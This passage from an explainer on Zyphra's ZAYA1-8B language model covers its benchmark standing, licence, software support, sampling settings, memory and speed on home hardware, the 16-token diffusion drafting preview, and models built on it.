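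The gap between ZAYA1-8B and the leading models is clearer on harder problems. On the 48 problems of APEX-shortlist, ZAYA1-8B reached 51.8% with 5.5 million tokens per problem, while the best model in MathArena's tests scored 94% the same month. The leading models were also being tested on contests that require full proofs, for which Zyphra has published no results. GPT-5 had earned only 38% of the points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, even when choosing the best of 32 proofs for each problem. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and answered 74% of a set of questions drawn from new research papers.

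## Running the released model

Zyphra released ZAYA1-8B's finished weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use, change or build commercial products on them, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. The base model's weights are a separate download, useful mainly to people who want to do their own fine-tuning or RL. People without suitable hardware can use the model on Zyphra's cloud service, as Washbourne and colleagues announced on the day of release.

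Zyphra has not released the training data. Users can run and retrain the model, but they can't reproduce it or search its data for a particular text.

Zyphra also appears to have published no safety evaluation, such as a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. The benchmarks that Washbourne and colleagues report cover mathematics, code, knowledge, instructions, style and tool use. The last stage of RL shaped the model's behavior, but its stated aims were better chat, style and instruction following. The model card has no safety results, and neither do Zyphra's pages on three later models: the diffusion and image-reading versions described below, and ZAYA1-74B-Preview.

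This means that a company offering the model to the public would have to do its own testing, not that the model is unsafe. The company would preferably test the exact copy it plans to use, because compression and fine-tuning can both change how a model behaves.

### Software support

Programs that run language models need code for each model design. At release, their existing code could not run ZAYA1-8B because it didn't handle the extra inputs that CCA stores or the routing vectors that pass from layer to layer.

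Zyphra therefore published its own versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library. Its version of vLLM seems to keep CCA's extra inputs in storage that vLLM already had for Mamba, another model design that carries information from token to token. The recommended launch command sets this storage to 32-bit precision, which Zyphra also used for CCA's stored state during RL.

Support in the standard programs has come slowly:

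| Program | Typical use | Support for ZAYA1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | Experiments and fine-tuning | In the standard version since July 2026 |
| vLLM | Serving many users | Zyphra's version; not on the official list in June 2026 |
| llama.cpp | Laptops and desktops | Modified versions only, as of August 2026 |

According to Hugging Face, ZAYA was added to transformers on July 1. In June, vLLM's *Supported Models* listed Zamba2, an older Zyphra model, but not ZAYA. vLLM can also use a model's code from transformers, but only for certain kinds of attention, so the July addition may not have been enough to make ZAYA1-8B work in vLLM.

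The lack of llama.cpp support matters most to home users. In May, JusteLeo released converted files and an experimental version of llama.cpp in *ZAYA1-8B-GGUF*, and warned of bugs and slow performance. The proposed change to llama.cpp was still a draft in August, according to *ZAYA1 8B ROCmFP4 GGUF*. Hugging Face automatically adds commands for llama.cpp, Ollama and similar programs to pages for such files, but these commands install the standard versions, which can't load the model.

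The layout of the weights changed in June, which can also cause compatibility problems. The original layout has 80 layers because it lists attention and experts separately, while the version in transformers has 40. Compressed copies made before the change, such as those from Ttimms, need software that supports the original layout. Washbourne and colleagues keep separate versions of vLLM and transformers for it.

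### Settings and multiple GPUs

Washbourne and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.0 for general use and 0.6 for code and tool use, with a top-p of 0.95 for both. With this top-p, the software keeps the most likely candidates for each token, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then drops the rest. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, it drops the last one. This should remove most of the stray tokens that Zyphra saw during RL, because each was extremely unlikely.

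The response limit should be high, because most of the model's RL training allowed responses of up to 81,920 tokens. Users can turn the reasoning trace off, as Hugging Face does in an example that asks for a haiku. Zyphra's tables have no separate scores for that mode.

Zyphra's version of vLLM can't use tensor parallelism for CCA, which means it can't divide the attention matrices among several GPUs. Zyphra doesn't give a reason, but one likely obstacle is that the model has only two key-value heads, so there is no simple way to split them among eight GPUs.

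Zyphra instead recommends combining data parallelism and expert parallelism. Each GPU keeps a full copy of the attention weights and handles its own users' requests, while the GPUs share out the experts. With eight GPUs, each one stores 2 of the 16 experts in every layer:

8.05 billion ÷ 8 + 0.79 billion ≈ 1.8 billion parameters, or 3.6 GB at 16 bits

With two GPUs, each would need about 9.6 GB for weights, so a pair of 12 GB cards could run the uncompressed model. This arrangement lets a company serve more people at once, but it barely speeds up any one response, because a single GPU still computes all the attention for that response.

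The transformers library can also put different layers on different GPUs. trohrbaugh tried this with Zyphra's 74-billion-parameter model and had to fix six places where the code assumed a single GPU (*Multi-GPU inference requires 6 patches to modeling_zaya.py*). Zyphra replied that it strongly recommends running the model with vLLM. The 8-billion-parameter model has largely the same architecture, so it may have had the same bugs.

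### Memory on a laptop or phone

All of the model's experts normally have to be in memory. The software could in theory leave them on disk and fetch them as needed, but at 16 bits each token uses about 1 GB of expert weights, so a drive that reads 5 GB per second would limit the model to roughly five tokens per second.

Most home users will instead quantize the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. The table adds the size of the KV cache, kept at 16 bits, to the actual file sizes. The programs themselves need some additional memory.

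| Precision | Weights (GB) | With 17,600 tokens of text (GB) | With 131,072 tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.7 | 18.4 | 23.1 |
| 8 bits | 9.2 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| 4 bits | 5.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 |

(Exactly 4 bits per parameter would give 4.4 GB. The real file is larger because it keeps the embedding, the routers and some of the convolutions at higher precision.)

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can't hold the 16-bit version but has plenty of room for the 4-bit one. The 4-bit version would barely fit on a phone with 8 GB, since the operating system and other apps share that memory, so a phone with 12 GB is more realistic. Zyphra says the model is suitable for personal devices but gives no measurements from a phone. A dense model with 0.76 billion parameters would need only about 0.4 GB at 4 bits.

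It's unclear how much accuracy the 4-bit copies lose. The creator of the 5.2 GB file tested it with only three easy questions, such as the capital of Japan, and ran no reasoning benchmark. Ttimms offers a 6.0 GB copy with everything at 4 bits and a 9.5 GB copy with better measured accuracy, which suggests that compressing every part lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Waiting for an answer

Compressing the model saves memory but hardly any time, at least with current software. On a computer with AMD's Ryzen AI MAX+ 395 chip, *ZAYA1 8B ROCmFP4 GGUF* reports 15.8 tokens per second for the 4-bit copy and 17.0 for the 16-bit version, even though the 16-bit version reads 3.4 times as much data per token. In a later session, the 4-bit copy reached 23.0 tokens per second.

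At 20 tokens per second, a 17,600-token response (the median length early in RL) takes about 15 minutes, and one that reaches the 81,920-token training limit takes over an hour. These times are probably underestimates, because attention takes longer as the text grows.

A good graphics card is much faster. t-timms measured 102.6 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti with 16 GB of memory, which cuts the median response to about three minutes. Recording the sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it, instead of issuing each operation separately for every token, made the model 12.8 times as fast. Without this, the card would have generated only about 8 tokens per second.

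On Zyphra's system, the light version of Markovian RSA took only about 0.4 times as long as a single long attempt, because it runs eight traces side by side. The numbers from t-timms suggest that a home user would save less. With eight responses at once, the card produced 407.4 tokens per second in total, or about 51 for each response. Suppose the light version runs three rounds and every trace uses its full 8,000 tokens:

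3 × 8,000 ÷ 51 ≈ 470 seconds

A single attempt on the same card would take that long only if it exceeded about 48,000 tokens. The light version would therefore save time only on problems that need unusually long reasoning. On a typical problem, it would take more than twice as long as a single attempt.

### A version that drafts 16 tokens at a time

On May 14, 2026, Zyphra introduced ZAYA1-8B-Diffusion-Preview, an experimental version of the model that can produce several tokens in one pass. Its theoretical speed-up is 4.6 or 7.7 times, depending on how strictly the software checks the tokens.

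The version is meant to ease a bottleneck in serving many users. To write the next token, a GPU reads the model's weights and the KV cache from memory. It can read the weights once for all users, but each user has a different cache. With 64 users, each 17,600 tokens into a response, the GPU reads about 46 GB of cache to write one token per user, compared with at most 17.7 GB of weights. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. If the model could write several tokens each time the GPU read the cache, the units would have more to do.

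Diffusion models for text do this by filling in a block of blank tokens together. Zyphra's version works as follows:

1. The software adds 16 blanks to the text, and the model fills them all in one pass.
2. In the next pass, the model computes how likely each drafted token would have been if it had written one token at a time. It can do this for the whole block at once because the draft is already there to read, like a prompt.
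3. The software accepts tokens from left to right until it rejects one. It replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft.

The model drafts new blocks in the same pass that checks the previous one. Zyphra estimates that an MI300X has enough spare computing capacity for about three such blocks.

If the drafting mode gave a token probability *q* and the one-at-a-time mode gives it *p*, the software accepts it with probability

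min(1, *p*/*q*)

If the only possible tokens are A and B, the drafting mode might give each a probability of 0.5, while the one-at-a-time mode gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The software then accepts every drafted B and 80% of drafted As, and replaces each rejected A with B. A appears 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8) and B 60%, exactly as in one-at-a-time writing, which is why Zyphra calls this sampler lossless. It accepts enough drafted tokens to give the 4.6-fold figure.

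The faster sampler averages the two modes' scores before checking. If the drafting mode gives A a score of 0.8 and the other mode gives it 0.2, the average is 0.5. The chance of accepting a drafted A rises from 25% to 62.5%, but A appears in half of the outputs instead of a fifth. Averaging raises the figure to 7.7 but lowers quality somewhat. Users can choose between the two samplers when they run the model.

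Both figures are based on accepted tokens, not running time. Zyphra notes that real speed-ups are harder to achieve because drafting adds work and the software for diffusion models is less developed. For example, if each pass took 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, the speed-ups would fall to about 3.1 and 5.1.

Zyphra made the diffusion preview with a published method called TiDAR, training the base model on another 1.1 trillion tokens and then applying SFT. It reports no systematic loss in benchmark scores with the lossless sampler, and gains on some tests, including LiveCodeBench. It credits some of the gains to better midtraining data than it had used for the original, so the data could also have hidden a loss caused by the conversion. The preview had not gone through RL, so its results don't show whether a diffusion version could match the finished ZAYA1-8B.

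### Other models built on ZAYA1-8B

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of ZAYA1-8B that can read images, using the image-processing part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Zyphra's model card, *ZAYA1-VL-8B*, describes two changes to the language model. Extra weights are used only for image tokens, and those tokens can attend to the whole image instead of only the parts that come earlier in the sequence.

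In Zyphra's own tests, the image model beats MolmoE, which has 1.2 billion active parameters and a similar total number, on 10 of the 13 benchmarks reported for both. It trails Qwen3.5-4B on 13 of 14, including the mathematics test MathVista, where it scored 64.0 to Qwen's 82.3. Zyphra trained the image model only on open data, but that doesn't apply to the language model it is built on. The image model has the same Apache 2.0 licence and needs another version of transformers.

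Users have also begun to adapt the model. *ZAYA1-8B Coder GGUF* describes a version that the user josephmayo fine-tuned for Python. Its average score on 50 programming prompts rose from 2.36 to 4.76 out of 10. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model that scored about 65% on LiveCodeBench in Zyphra's tests, so the 50-prompt test may have cut off its reasoning or graded it by something other than whether the code worked. Another user, t-timms, has started fine-tuning a version for tool use, the original model's weakest area.

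ZAYA1-74B-Preview shares most of ZAYA1-8B's design, but Zyphra trained it separately, so its weights are different. In half of its layers, attention covers only the most recent 4,000 tokens. Zyphra found that this cut the KV cache by nearly half without hurting results on long texts. The preview has no chat training, so it is a starting point for developers, not a replacement for ZAYA1-8B.
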